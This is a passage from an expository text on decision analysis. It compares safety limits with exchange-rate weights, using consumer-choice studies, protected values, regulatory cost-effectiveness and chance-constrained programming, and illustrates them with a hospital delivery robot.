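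Stewart found that two biases, anchoring and avoidance of sure loss, could substantially degrade the results. Avoidance of sure loss is the tendency to resist any outcome that is certain to be worse than the reference level. A manager with this bias might refuse to set her delivery target below what her present robot achieves, even if a slightly lower target would lead the computer to a policy with far fewer collisions. Stewart simulated the people, so the study measures how much damage these biases would do, but not how common they are.

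### Shoppers who break their own limits

Most of the evidence on whether people keep to their limits comes from market research. In conjoint analysis, people judge descriptions of whole products, and a computer estimates from those judgments how much they value each feature. To shorten the interview, some programs begin with a question about which features are completely unacceptable, then drop every product that has one.

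Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988), in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, tested whether people stand by the levels they call unacceptable. Respondents often ignored these limits when they later judged whole products, although the wording of the instructions made a difference. Noreen Klein had found much the same. Sawtooth Software sells a program that includes a question about unacceptable levels, but advises customers to leave that question out because respondents are "too willing to discard levels".

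Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz (2010), in *The Influence of Attribute Cutoffs on Consumers' Choices of a Functional Food*, asked 1,009 Canadians about their limits for cooking oil, including the most they would pay for a litre. Each person then made six choices between two oils, with the option of buying neither. The last column of the table gives the number of violations divided by the number of choices that people with that limit made.

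| Stated limit | Share of people who stated it | Choices that broke it | Share of those people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only oil from Canada | 33% | 311 | 15% |
| No fortified ingredients | 8% | 56 | 11% |
| No genetically modified ingredients | 39% | 99 | 4% |
| At most $2.49 | 12% | 399 | 57% |
| At most $4.99 | 39% | 555 | 24% |
| At most $7.49 | 8% | 53 | 11% |

People who said they would pay at most $2.49 chose an oil above that price more than half the time, though they could always have declined both oils. The $7.49 row means little, because the most expensive oil cost $7.50. Ding and colleagues report that 1,644 of 6,054 choices, or 27%, exceeded the stated limit, but their counts for the separate limits add up to only 1,473, so the true share is probably no higher than 24%.

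People broke their limit on genetic modification much less often than their limits on price. This fits a finding by Green and colleagues that people are less likely to break a limit on an attribute that matters to them. A limit on collisions with patients may therefore be firmer than a shopper's price limit. The choices of oil were also hypothetical, so people who went over their price limits spent no real money.

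To describe this behaviour, Ding and colleagues used a model from Swait (2001), *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*. An option that breaks a limit stays on the list but loses points:

score = V(x) − Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ(x)

Here V(x) is the ordinary score, eᵢ(x) is how far option x goes beyond the person's limit on attribute i, and pᵢ is the penalty per unit. If the penalty is infinite, the person never breaks the limit, and if it is zero, the stated limit has no effect.

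The estimated penalties were mostly between these extremes. A label saying that an oil contained genetically modified ingredients reduced the odds of choosing it by about a quarter among people with no limit on such ingredients, and by almost nine tenths among people with one. Ding and colleagues found no penalty for crossing the $2.49 limit once they allowed for differences in taste, so the people who named it may have meant only that they like cheap oil.

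Including the limits made the model fit people's choices considerably better. But a model that better fits the choices used to build it may not predict new ones any better. In *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992) found that, with a computerised interview, a model that eliminated every option with an "unacceptable" feature predicted worse than one that gave such features a low value. The second model predicted no better than one that ignored the question about unacceptable features.

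The strongest evidence that people keep to their stated limits comes from real job choices. V. Srinivasan asked 54 business students which features would make them reject a job, however attractive it was otherwise. Several months later, none of them had accepted an offer with a feature they had ruled out. This may be because the question explained plainly what "totally unacceptable" meant, and because a job matters more than a bottle of oil. But it may also be that few of the students received a tempting offer that broke their limits.

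### Good options just over the line

A person may break her own limit when she sees an option that tempts her. But if an organisation screens out the options that fail her limit before she sees them, she may never learn that such an option existed.

Suppose the hospital invites bids for a robot and rejects any with more than 3 collisions a week. Policy C from the earlier sections makes 70 deliveries a week with 1 collision, policy D makes 76 with 3, and a new bid, F, makes 95 with 3.1. At the manager's rate of five deliveries per collision, F is worth 95 − 15.5 = 79.5, compared with 65 for C and 61 for D. The limit removes F, and a buyer who then picks the robot with the most deliveries gets D. The hospital has given up 19 deliveries a week to avoid one collision every ten weeks, as though a collision were as bad as 190 missed deliveries.

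A measured difference between 3 and 3.1 collisions a week may be due to chance. Suppose the hospital tests each robot for ten weeks and accepts those with at most 30 collisions. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, a robot whose true average is 3 a week has a 45% chance of failing, and one whose true average is 3.5 has nearly a 25% chance of passing.

*A Theory of Cutoff Formation Under Imperfect Information* analyses this kind of screening, in which an imperfect indicator that is easy to obtain decides which options get a closer look that takes more effort. It distinguishes a level cutoff, such as 3 collisions, from a quota, such as the three bids with the fewest collisions. With a quota of three, the manager would have seen F. A quota always leaves her something to choose from, but it does not protect patients if every robot on the market is dangerous.

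How strict a screening limit should be depends on how much the hospital can trust the indicator and on how the attributes are related. If robots that avoid people well also navigate well, the ones with few collisions will make the most deliveries, so a strict limit will remove few of the fastest robots. If safety and speed conflict, as they do among the hospital's policies, a strict limit will remove many of the fastest robots.

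Huber and Klein (1991), in *Adapting Cutoffs to the Choice Environment*, found that consumers set stricter cutoffs when the information about an attribute was more reliable and when attributes tended to improve together. But people adapted to the relationship between attributes only when somebody told them about it, not when they had to work it out from a list of options. A manager who reads twenty bids may therefore not notice that the safest robots are also the slowest, and may set the same limit she would have set if they were the fastest.

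### Things people say they would never trade

Some people refuse to put any price on an outcome. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, describe values that people resist trading for anything else, especially money. They propose that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about consequences. Someone with such a value for forests may think it wrong to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees.

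A person who truly held a protected value against collisions would have an infinite exchange rate, which no penalty coefficient could express. A limit of zero collisions could express it, but the hospital could meet that limit only by leaving the robot switched off.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) ran seven experiments to see how absolute protected values are. In the first, they read 50 students a list of 13 actions and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" 57% of the time, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its waste in a river. When the interviewer then asked for a benefit that would justify the action, students could think of one for about half of their "never" answers, but they withdrew only about 10% of those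 answers.

The effect was stronger in a later experiment with 63 people. For each of half the actions on a list, some of them had to write down a benefit large enough to justify it, and then they answered all the original questions again. Absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those actions and barely changed for the others (46% before, 47% after). Most of the benefits named by people with protected values were of the same kind as the harm, such as saving many lives by sacrificing a few. About half the time, people who had named a sufficient benefit still said that no benefit could be great enough.

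People's absolute limits weakened further when harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic deaths or extinctions. Some held that the wheat was unacceptable if it did any harm. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, these people approved it in 43% of cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5%. The others approved it in 86% and 34% of cases, respectively.

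These people may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, so in another experiment Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence of a side effect to 125, as well as its probability. The amount influenced people with protected values about as much as it did everyone else, though an absolute rule should not depend on it. More than half the time, people who had said that an action was acceptable only if it carried no risk accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single occurrence.

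Small probabilities also add up. Suppose the manager says that no benefit justifies hitting a patient but accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision on each delivery. If a thousand hospitals each run a robot that makes 90 deliveries a week, they will make about 4.7 million deliveries a year and have about 47 collisions. As Baron and Leshner point out, applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. Anyone who accepts the risk for a single delivery but rejects the 47 collisions has not settled on a limit for the whole system.

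Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest that when someone refuses any trade, an analyst could ask about amounts of harm small enough that people will consider one, then extrapolate to larger amounts. They leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation. The manager might reasonably reject it, since she could be willing to risk one bruised shin but not ten broken hips.

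### When a limit should hold anyway

When a stated limit and a choice conflict, the choice may be the mistake. Bush, Colombo and Hanley took this view in *Should all choices count?* (2009), which surveyed 419 tourists visiting Rwanda to see mountain gorillas. Each tourist made nine choices between treks that differed in price, length, group size and other features. They also stated limits, including the most they would pay above the current fee of $375. Half gave their limits before choosing and half afterwards.

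Some tourists chose treks that cost more than the maximum they had stated. Bush and colleagues suspected that people spend too freely in surveys, so they changed choices that exceeded the limit by more than a set tolerance to "no trip". They tried tolerances from 4% to 150% of the stated maximum, and the changes appreciably affected their estimates of how much people would pay. Conclusions about what people want therefore depend on whether the analyst trusts the limits or the choices.

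Limits can also protect people from decisions they expect to regret. A bidder sets a maximum before an auction because she knows she may get carried away. If she then bids more, she has done what the limit was meant to prevent, and she may regret it the next day. Baron and Leshner make a similar point about protected values. People who notice that they have violated one may regret what they did rather than change the value, and their guilt is a sign that they sincerely hold it.

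Baron and Leshner take a further argument from utilitarian philosophy, that people should follow some rules without exception even though justified exceptions exist. If justified exceptions are rare and people often think they have found one when they haven't, they will do better by never making any. Most political terrorists, for instance, believe they serve the greater good, and with hindsight almost none were right. A ward manager under pressure to clear a backlog is likewise poorly placed to judge whether this week justifies a fourth collision.

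Few people gave this reason themselves. When Baron and Leshner offered it to 50 people as one of several answers, the participants chose it in 9% of cases. In 38%, they said they could not imagine any situation that would make the action acceptable. The slippery-slope argument was more popular. In the wheat study, people agreed about a quarter of the time that allowing justified exceptions would lead to unjustified ones.

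In these experiments, Baron and Leshner asked people to think of benefits that would justify breaking a rule, but never asked those who were willing to trade to think of harms that would justify having one. In one experiment, challenges weakened some protected values, but people became stricter about actions that nobody had challenged, and the overall share of protected values hardly changed. A supplier who wants the hospital to relax its limit will also present only the benefits. If the manager gives way whenever someone describes a large enough benefit, her limit does little to protect the patients, who bear the risk and have no part in the discussion.

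These arguments support keeping a limit, but not any particular number. A duty to patients can explain why the manager should keep to a limit of 3 collisions once she has promised it, but not why she promised 3 instead of 2 or 4. She may have picked 3 because the previous robot had 5.

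## What trade-offs do safety limits imply?

If a looser limit would allow more deliveries, the manager's limit of 3 commits the hospital to an exchange rate equal to the limit's shadow price, whatever her reason for choosing it. She may never have thought about this rate, and people who set limits separately can commit themselves to very different rates.

### Two wards, two limits

The robot that engineers can tune continuously makes 50 + 20√c deliveries a week when it has c collisions. Slightly loosening a limit of c gains 10/√c deliveries per extra collision. A limit of 9 therefore implies a rate of 3.3 deliveries per collision, a limit of 4 implies 5, and a limit of 1 implies 10.

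Suppose two wards have identical robots, and one manager sets a limit of 1 collision while the other sets a limit of 9. Together the robots make 70 + 110 = 180 deliveries and have 10 collisions. If both managers had chosen 4, the robots would have made the same number of deliveries with 8 collisions. Neither manager could have noticed this by looking only at her own ward.

Giving every ward the same limit doesn't solve the problem, because wards differ. If the second ward has long corridors where speed matters more, its robot might make 50 + 40√c deliveries a week. A limit of 4 implies a rate of 5 deliveries per extra collision in the first ward and 10 in the second. Limits of 1.6 and 6.4 would equalise the rates at 7.9 and add 6.5 deliveries a week, with the same total of 8 collisions. But the robot would hit people in the second ward 6.4 times a week instead of 4, and they might reasonably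 object.

A limit's implied rate depends on what the robot can do, so it is weak evidence of what the manager values. She can still use the rate to check her limit. If she learns that the limit gives up 10 deliveries for each collision it prevents and thinks this is too many, she can loosen it. But her opinion of the rate may be wrong too. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes people often make when they state such rates.

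### How bad is a shortage?

Inventory managers often choose a service level, which is the chance that their stock will cover all demand in a period. The exchange rate behind it is easy to calculate. Suppose a hospital pharmacy orders a drug once a month and any leftover doses expire. Each leftover dose costs h, each missing dose costs b, and F(Q) is the chance that demand is no higher than the order Q. One more dose wastes h with probability F(Q) and avoids a cost of b with probability 1 − F(Q). The pharmacy should keep adding doses until the two balance:

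h·F(Q) = b·(1 − F(Q)), so F(Q) = b/(b + h)

Turning the formula round gives b = h·F/(1 − F), the shortage cost that a chosen service level implies.

| Service level | Implied cost of a shortage |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3h |
| 90% | 9h |
| 95% | 19h |
| 99% | 99h |
| 99.9% | 999h |

The shopkeeper in the previous section lost €3 on each unsold item and €9 in profit on each missed sale, so her best order was 225 items, which gave a service level of 75%. If she aims for 95% because it sounds like good service, she will order 285 items, as though each missed sale cost her €57. Her expected losses from leftovers and missed sales will rise from €337.50 to €409.50 a season.

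A uniform service level can imply even odder values. Suppose the pharmacy aims for 95% on both an emergency allergy injection, which costs €10 to discard, and a skin cream, which costs €100 to discard. It is then acting as though a missing injection costs €190 and a missing tube of cream costs €1,900, though no pharmacist would say so.

Small differences between high service levels also imply large differences in how bad a shortage is judged to be. Someone who chooses 99% instead of 95% is treating a shortage as 99 times as bad as a leftover dose instead of 19 times, which is more than a fivefold increase. Conversely, a judgment of this ratio that is wrong by a factor of two still leads to a service level close to the right one. A pharmacist who thinks a shortage is 19 times as bad as a leftover dose, when it is really 38 times as bad, will aim for 95% when she should aim for 97.4%.

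### What a year of life costs

Much like the managers of the two wards, different government agencies set limits on different hazards. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues gathered the costs of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States, including medical treatments, safety equipment and controls on toxic substances. The cost per year of life saved ranged from less than zero, for measures that save more money than they cost, to $99 billion.

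Tengs later described the research in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a free-market think tank. The table shows some of the report's examples.

| Measure | Cost per year of life saved | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell screening for black newborns | $236 | For 80% of them |
| Safer working practices in electricity generation | $59,000 | No |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | For some patients |
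| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | On 3% of buses |
| Radiation controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | Yes |
| Benzene controls in waste operations | $19 million | Yes |
| Benzene controls at chemical plant vents | $530 million | No |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the benzene rule for waste operations, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) considered the rule for electricity workers but did not adopt it. If both agencies cared only about years of life, the EPA valued a year at $19 million or more and OSHA valued it at less than $59,000.

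These figures are averages, and the rate implied by a limit is usually higher, because each further reduction in harm tends to require a larger sacrifice than the one before. For example, cutting the robot's collisions from 9 to 1 loses an average of 5 deliveries per collision avoided, but the rate at a limit of 1 is 10 deliveries per collision.

In a 1996 follow-up, Tengs and Graham estimated how many lives were lost because of the differences. They had national data for 185 of the measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life saved would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life and prevented roughly 60,000 more deaths a year. The last measure funded this way would have cost about $600,000 per year of life saved. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending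 amounted to "statistical murder".

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that much of the money was not being spent, so redirecting it could not save lives. She pointed out that the EPA had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up. Tengs had stated that the study assumed no implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 of the 79 as partly in use.

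In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) restated the finding as a general claim that moving resources to more cost-effective measures saves more lives for the same money. On the missing rules, Tengs replied that experts had estimated how far companies took such measures voluntarily. Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* answered that companies were unlikely to voluntarily adopt controls costing millions of dollars per life saved, and that Tengs still had not disclosed which rules the experts meant.

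The $99 billion figure has a similar problem. It comes from a control on chloroform at paper mills that the EPA never proposed. Regulators had implemented none of the nine toxin controls among the ten most expensive measures, so the top of the range mostly reflects what they were unwilling to pay for.

Some of the spread also reflects disagreement between analysts. The 1995 study lists arsenic controls at glass plants twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, because it drew on two analyses of the same measure.

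Heinzerling also criticized the studies for leaving out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which many environmental rules exist to prevent, and for discounting future years of life by 5% a year. At that rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year today, and a rule that prevents a cancer death in 20 years looks 2.7 times as expensive per year of life as one that prevents the same death now. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, and that without discounting it would always seem better to invest the money and save more lives later.

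Heinzerling's criticisms make the figure of 60,000 deaths unreliable, but they do less to weaken the claim that the implied rates differ. Newborn screening and the phosphorus controls were both in use, and their costs per year of life saved differ by a factor of about 23,000, far more than the twentyfold disagreement over glass plants. The data are weaker evidence about limits in particular, because more than half of the potential gain came from medical care and less than 2% came from moving money between EPA programmes. Most of the lost years of life were therefore due to treatments that people weren't getting, and few to badly chosen pollution limits.

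### Reasons for different rates

Tengs and Graham's calculation treats a year of life as equally valuable whoever gains it and whatever the source of the danger. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, rejects the idea that it doesn't matter who gains, because adding up benefits across society can justify making a few people miserable for the sake of everyone else. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. By that standard, the hospital can't defend 6.4 collisions a week in the second ward by pointing to the total for both wards.

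Fischhoff is equally critical of setting a single acceptable level of risk for all technologies. People accept risks as part of a course of action. For example, a driver who accepts extra danger to pass a slow car may later postpone a trip home until the drunk drivers are off the road. A typical standard might cap the chance of death from a plant's emissions at one in a million for someone who lives at its boundary for 70 years. Such a standard doesn't distinguish between a worker who chose to live there for the cheap housing and a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant arrived.

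When the EPA surveyed the standards of government bodies and independent institutions, it found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. It listed relevant considerations, including whether people accept the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is reversible, and what the alternatives are.

Ordinary people's limits vary too. In the 1970s, psychologists asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit, and they thought most of the risks were too high. But they judged higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities, so they were making a trade-off even though the psychologists had asked them for a limit.

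When two limits imply different rates, the difference may be a mistake, or there may be a good reason for it. A manager has a good reason if she set a limit of 1 because her patients have brittle bones, but not if she copied the number from the robot's brochure.

### When free information looks harmful

Some safety limits cap the probability of failure, as in chance-constrained programming, a method from stochastic programming (the branch of optimisation that deals with uncertainty). It finds the best plan whose probability of failure stays below a set level. Specifying safety this way can make a person appear worse off for knowing more, even though it seems natural.

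Suppose an action is worth 10, before counting the harm done if it fails, and fails 4% of the time. The limit is 5%, so the action is allowed. The only alternative is a safe fallback worth 2. A free test then becomes available. With probability 0.6 it will show that the action cannot fail, and with probability 0.4 it will show that the chance of failure is 10%. If the limit applies after the test, the person has to use the fallback whenever the result is bad, and her expected value is

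0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

Without the test she would have had 10, so she seems to lose 3.2 by looking at free information.

The limit applies to the average failure rate before the test, but to each case separately after it. The average was 4% because the safe cases offset the dangerous ones. The comparison of 10 with 6.8 also leaves out the benefit of reducing the chance of failure from 4% to zero, because the limit treats every failure rate under 5% as equally good.

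The paradox disappears if an exchange rate assigns a fixed penalty to each failure and the person chooses whatever is best before or after the test.

| Cost of a failure | Best value without the test | Best value with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

If the cost of failure is 50, she takes the action whatever the result, so the test neither helps nor harms her. If it is 100, a bad result leads her to reject an action that isn't worth its risk. The test breaks even at a cost of 80, where the action's advantage of 8 over the fallback equals the expected cost of a 10% chance of failure.

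R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example of the paradox in which perfect information was even more harmful than a sample. The same pattern appears here with a different test, one that shows a 50% chance of failure once in a hundred times and about 3.5% otherwise. This test lowers the expected value from 10 to 9.92, while knowing in advance exactly when the action will fail lowers it to 9.68.

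Blau's example started an argument that lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper, who had developed goal programming, disputed the dilemma in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). Hogan, Morris and Thompson made a broader criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), which calls the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They compared it with models that include the cost of correcting a failure, and argued that a probability limit can be mathematically equivalent to such a model without being economically equivalent.

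In the pharmacy example, when a shortage costs 19 times as much as a leftover dose, a 95% service level and the cost formula lead to the same order. If the cost of discarding a dose doubles, the formula lowers the best service level to 19/21, or 90.5%, but the rule stays at 95% unless someone changes it.

Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that their critics' simple example was wrong. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called this a side issue that did not affect their own conclusions.

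In 1985, R. Jagannathan removed the paradox by giving the decision maker a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much she wants them. I. H. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that this changed the problem and so didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) gave a counterexample to a step in LaValle's argument. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a probability limit. LaValle's objection also applies to the table above, where the paradox disappears because a penalty for failure has replaced the limit.

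A person can keep the limit and avoid the paradox by applying it once, to the whole plan, before the test. She may then take the action whatever the result, because the overall chance of failure is still 4%. The test cannot hurt her, since she is free to ignore it. But under this plan she goes ahead even after learning that her chance of failure is 10%, twice the limit. A patient who gets that result will not be reassured by the fact that other patients faced no risk.

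A constrained Markov decision process works this way because it limits an expected total. The paradox returns if an overseer reapplies the same limit whenever new information arrives. The system's developer would then have a reason not to run the test.

### Why organisations still use limits

A safety limit can be easier to agree on because it leaves its exchange rate unstated. If the manager thinks a collision is as bad as 5 missed deliveries and a nurse thinks it is as bad as 8, their best limits for the adjustable robot are 4 and 1.6. They can settle on 3 without either changing her mind about how bad a collision is. To settle on an exchange rate, they would have to state in writing how many missed deliveries are as bad as a patient's injury, and people with protected values may refuse to do that.

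Fischhoff lists several practical advantages of a fixed acceptable level, though he opposes using the same level for every technology. Designers get a clear target. Regulators can settle the ethical questions once, when they set the standard, and leave technical staff to check compliance mechanically. People can judge whether the regulator is protecting them even if they don't understand the technology.

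The law may forbid officials to weigh safety against cost. Fischhoff describes a court ruling on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, that barred the EPA from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when it set the acceptable level of risk. Meanwhile, a presidential order required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations.

Limits are also easier to enforce, although this advantage is less clear. An inspector can check a limit from collision records alone, but to check an exchange rate she also has to know what else the robot could have done, and the supplier has a strong incentive to misstate that. The hospital could instead turn the exchange rate into a fee that the supplier pays for each collision, which an inspector could check from the records alone. The fee would put the same price on a collision in every ward, which separate limits do not.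 But it would not cap the number of collisions, and a supplier with a fast enough robot might choose to pay the fee rather than prevent them.

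## What happens when weights and thresholds are compared directly?

Most experiments test people's weights or their limits, but not both, so they can't show which kind of number people give better. Few have had the same people, or similar groups, try each. The comparison that most resembles a designer's choice between a penalised and a constrained learner favoured weights, while the best-known trial of aspiration levels favoured levels. Both results have explanations other than the kind of number people gave.

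### Stating somebody else's goal

In *Source Selection Languages*, Galpin, Abel and Paton (2018) had crowd workers express the same goals as both weights and thresholds. The workers had to retrieve useful records from a database of properties collected from websites, and many of the records were incomplete. Each record had scores from 0 to 1 for the quality of its price, location and room information. A record with both street and town scored 1 for location, one with only the town scored 0.5, and one with only the street scored 0.2.

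In the version with weights, each statement compared two criteria in words, as in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), such as "price quality is of very strong importance over location quality". In the version with limits, each statement named one quality to maximise and set minimum levels for others, such as the best room information among records with a location score of at least 0.5. The version with limits has the same structure as a constrained Markov decision process.

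The workers read a description of what somebody needed and picked the best of four ready-made statements. Galpin and colleagues ranked the statements by how well the retrieved records fitted the description. They gave 3 points for the best statement, 1 for the second best and none for the other two, so a worker who guessed would average 33% of the available points.

Of the 34 people who responded, 20 showed that they understood the tasks, and the analysis used 18 of those 20. They averaged 83% with weights and 50% with limits, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gap depended on the task. When the task called for good location information or good room information, they scored only 33% with limits, no better than guessing, probably because a list of limits cannot express "or". Another task called for good prices without complete location data, which suits limits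 better, and there the scores with weights and limits did not differ significantly.

The workers rated weights at 61 out of 100 for ease of use and limits at 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some preferred words to numbers, while others said specific numbers made the task clearer. Several rated limits easier to use, although most of them had done better with weights. A preference for limits is therefore poor evidence that people use them well.

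*Pairwise comparisons or constrained optimization?* (Abel, Galpin and colleagues, 2022) reports two crowdsourced experiments. The first again tested whether workers could recognise the best statement, and the second had them construct statements themselves. Overall, they again did significantly better with weights and rated the two forms almost equally usable.

These results don't show that the ward manager should state a weight. To set a limit, workers had to remember that 0.5 meant a town without a street, whereas the weight statements contained no numbers. The manager would have no such code to remember, because she already knows what a collision is. The descriptions also favoured weights in places. One said the person was "not worried about price data", which translates almost directly into a judgment of importance.

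The 2018 scores also did not measure how good the retrieved data were. Galpin and colleagues compared each answer with the best of the four statements in the same form, so a worker could get full marks for choosing the best weights even when weights expressed the task badly. The scores depended, too, on how tempting the wrong answers were. Because the workers were expressing somebody else's goal, the experiment tested whether they could translate a goal into a formula, not whether they could work out what they wanted.

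### Students who searched with levels

The aspiration-level interactive method (AIM) is a computer program that helps a person choose from a list by adjusting the levels she hopes to reach. *An Aspiration-Level Interactive Model for Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Lotfi, Stewart and Zionts, 1992) distinguishes three kinds of level. Every option has to meet a "must" level, the person hopes for a "want" level but may give it up, and improvement beyond an "ignore" level no longer matters to her.

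The program first sets each want level at the median of the list. For the robot policies A to E, that means 80 deliveries and 4 collisions a week. It shows the manager that 60% of the policies reach each level, but only B (20%) reaches both. It also shows her the next better and next worse values for deliveries (90 and 76) and for collisions (3 and 5).

Suppose she tries 90 deliveries and 3 collisions. Now 40% of the policies reach each level, but none reaches both. The program uses a formula much like the reference point method's to find the nearest efficient policy, which is B again. The formula gives an attribute more weight when its level is closer to the best available value, so setting a more demanding level for an attribute also increases its weight.

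Lotfi and colleagues tested AIM on 49 second-year MBA students in Buffalo, New York, and analysed the results of 47. The students chose from 33 washing machines and from 124 personal computers. For each list, they used both AIM and Expert Choice, a program that uses AHP, in varying orders. They then made a final choice from the printed list, and could keep or reject the choices they had reached with the programs.

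| Result for 47 students | AIM | Expert Choice | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same washing machine as final choice | 26 | 15 | – |
| Same computer as final choice | 27 | 6 | – |
| Chose an inefficient computer | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Average minutes, washing machines | 16.1 | 16.5 | – |
| Average minutes, computers | 15.9 | 21.2 | – |

The students also answered 20 questions about each program. Sixteen answers significantly favoured AIM, including those on the quality of the solution and the accuracy of the information, so the students evidently trusted its results more. The programs did not differ significantly on user-friendliness, clarity, speed or help with setting priorities.

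The final choice is a reasonable measure because it doesn't depend on either program's formula, but it is rough. Ten students chose an inefficient computer, one dominated by another on the list. Seventeen chose one that neither program had led them to. Students may also have returned to AIM's suggestion because they had spent a quarter of an hour working towards it.

The programs differed in more than the numbers students had to give. AIM showed students how many options met their levels, gave them a suggestion and let them try again. The AHP model grouped computer prices into seven bands, from "lowest" to "highest", and treated all prices within a band alike. The computers students chose with Expert Choice cost on average $1,444 more than their final choices, while those they chose with AIM cost $116 less. The price bands could explain some of this difference, as could weights on price that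 did not reflect how widely the prices varied.

### Is it the levels or the feedback?

A person who adjusts levels ten times learns more along the way than a person who states weights once. If she is also happier with her result, the reason may be that she set levels instead of weights, or that she had ten rounds to learn. The older experiments on interactive methods rarely separate the two effects.

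*Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* describes an early laboratory experiment in which business students and managers planned production, stock and labour for a fictitious company. They used two structured methods and, as a control, simple trial and error, which lets people see results and change their minds without answering a special kind of question. With a similar control, Lotfi and colleagues could have shown how much the levels added to an ordinary search.

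A study can also vary interaction without involving thresholds. Klein, Moskowitz and Ravindran (1986) compared measuring a person's utility function in advance with asking her to choose between pairs of options during the search. They judged the methods by ease of use, which solutions people preferred and how much insight each gave. Any difference between the methods would have to come from something other than thresholds, such as when and how the questions were asked.

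*Experimental consideration of preference in decision making under certainty* (1995) comes closest among these studies to testing weights against free exploration. University students worked on a problem with three criteria using SMART, which asks for weights, and NAIVE, a non-directed search that lets preferences emerge along the way. They also ranked the options by overall judgment. Both methods matched these rankings significantly better than other techniques did. The students preferred NAIVE, although it had no clear advantage over SMART in matching their rankings.

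Some of the students also ranked options as if they had a value function that an analyst could measure, and others did not. The experimenters recommended that analysts find out which group a person belongs to before choosing a method, at least for small problems. If they are right, averaging over everyone could hide that weights suit some people and searching suits others. *Capturing decision maker preference* (1997) added a third method, the Zionts–Wallenius technique, and tested all three on business undergraduates.

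Buchanan (1994) had 24 management students work on two quite different problems using three interactive methods, and found that preferences among the methods varied significantly. Like Wierzbicki, Buchanan saw helping people learn about their own preferences as part of a method's purpose.

### Thresholds that patients give in exchange for a benefit

Health researchers regularly ask patients for thresholds using the threshold technique. They offer a treatment with a fixed benefit and raise its risk until the patient refuses it. For example, in *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined having joint pain and a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. A year of preventive treatment would cut that chance to 20% but carry three risks.

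If a participant accepted the treatment at the starting risk levels, the researchers raised one risk and held the other two constant until she changed her mind. If she refused, they lowered that risk instead. Her maximum acceptable risk is the highest risk she would tolerate in exchange for the benefit.

Suppose she accepts the treatment until the chance of a serious infection reaches 5%. She is accepting 5 percentage points of infection risk for a 40-point reduction in arthritis risk, so one point of infection risk is as bad to her as 8 points of arthritis risk. If another treatment reduced arthritis risk by only 20 points, the same exchange rate would make her maximum acceptable infection risk 2.5%.

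The patient's threshold is therefore an exchange rate in different units. The researcher adjusts one attribute until she is indifferent, as an analyst does in the trade-off method, and *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* analyses such answers with an additive value model. A manager who fixes a limit of 3 collisions has not answered this kind of question, because nobody has told her how many deliveries she will get in return. So the success of the threshold technique in medicine does little to support limits that people set without seeing the benefit.

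The maximum risk a patient will accept also depends on the care they would otherwise have. *Different diseases, different needs* asked people with lysosomal storage disorders, a group of rare inherited diseases, how much risk they would accept from gene therapy compared with their current care. Someone whose current treatment works well has less to gain from gene therapy, so she should state a lower maximum even if she fears the side effects no more than others do.

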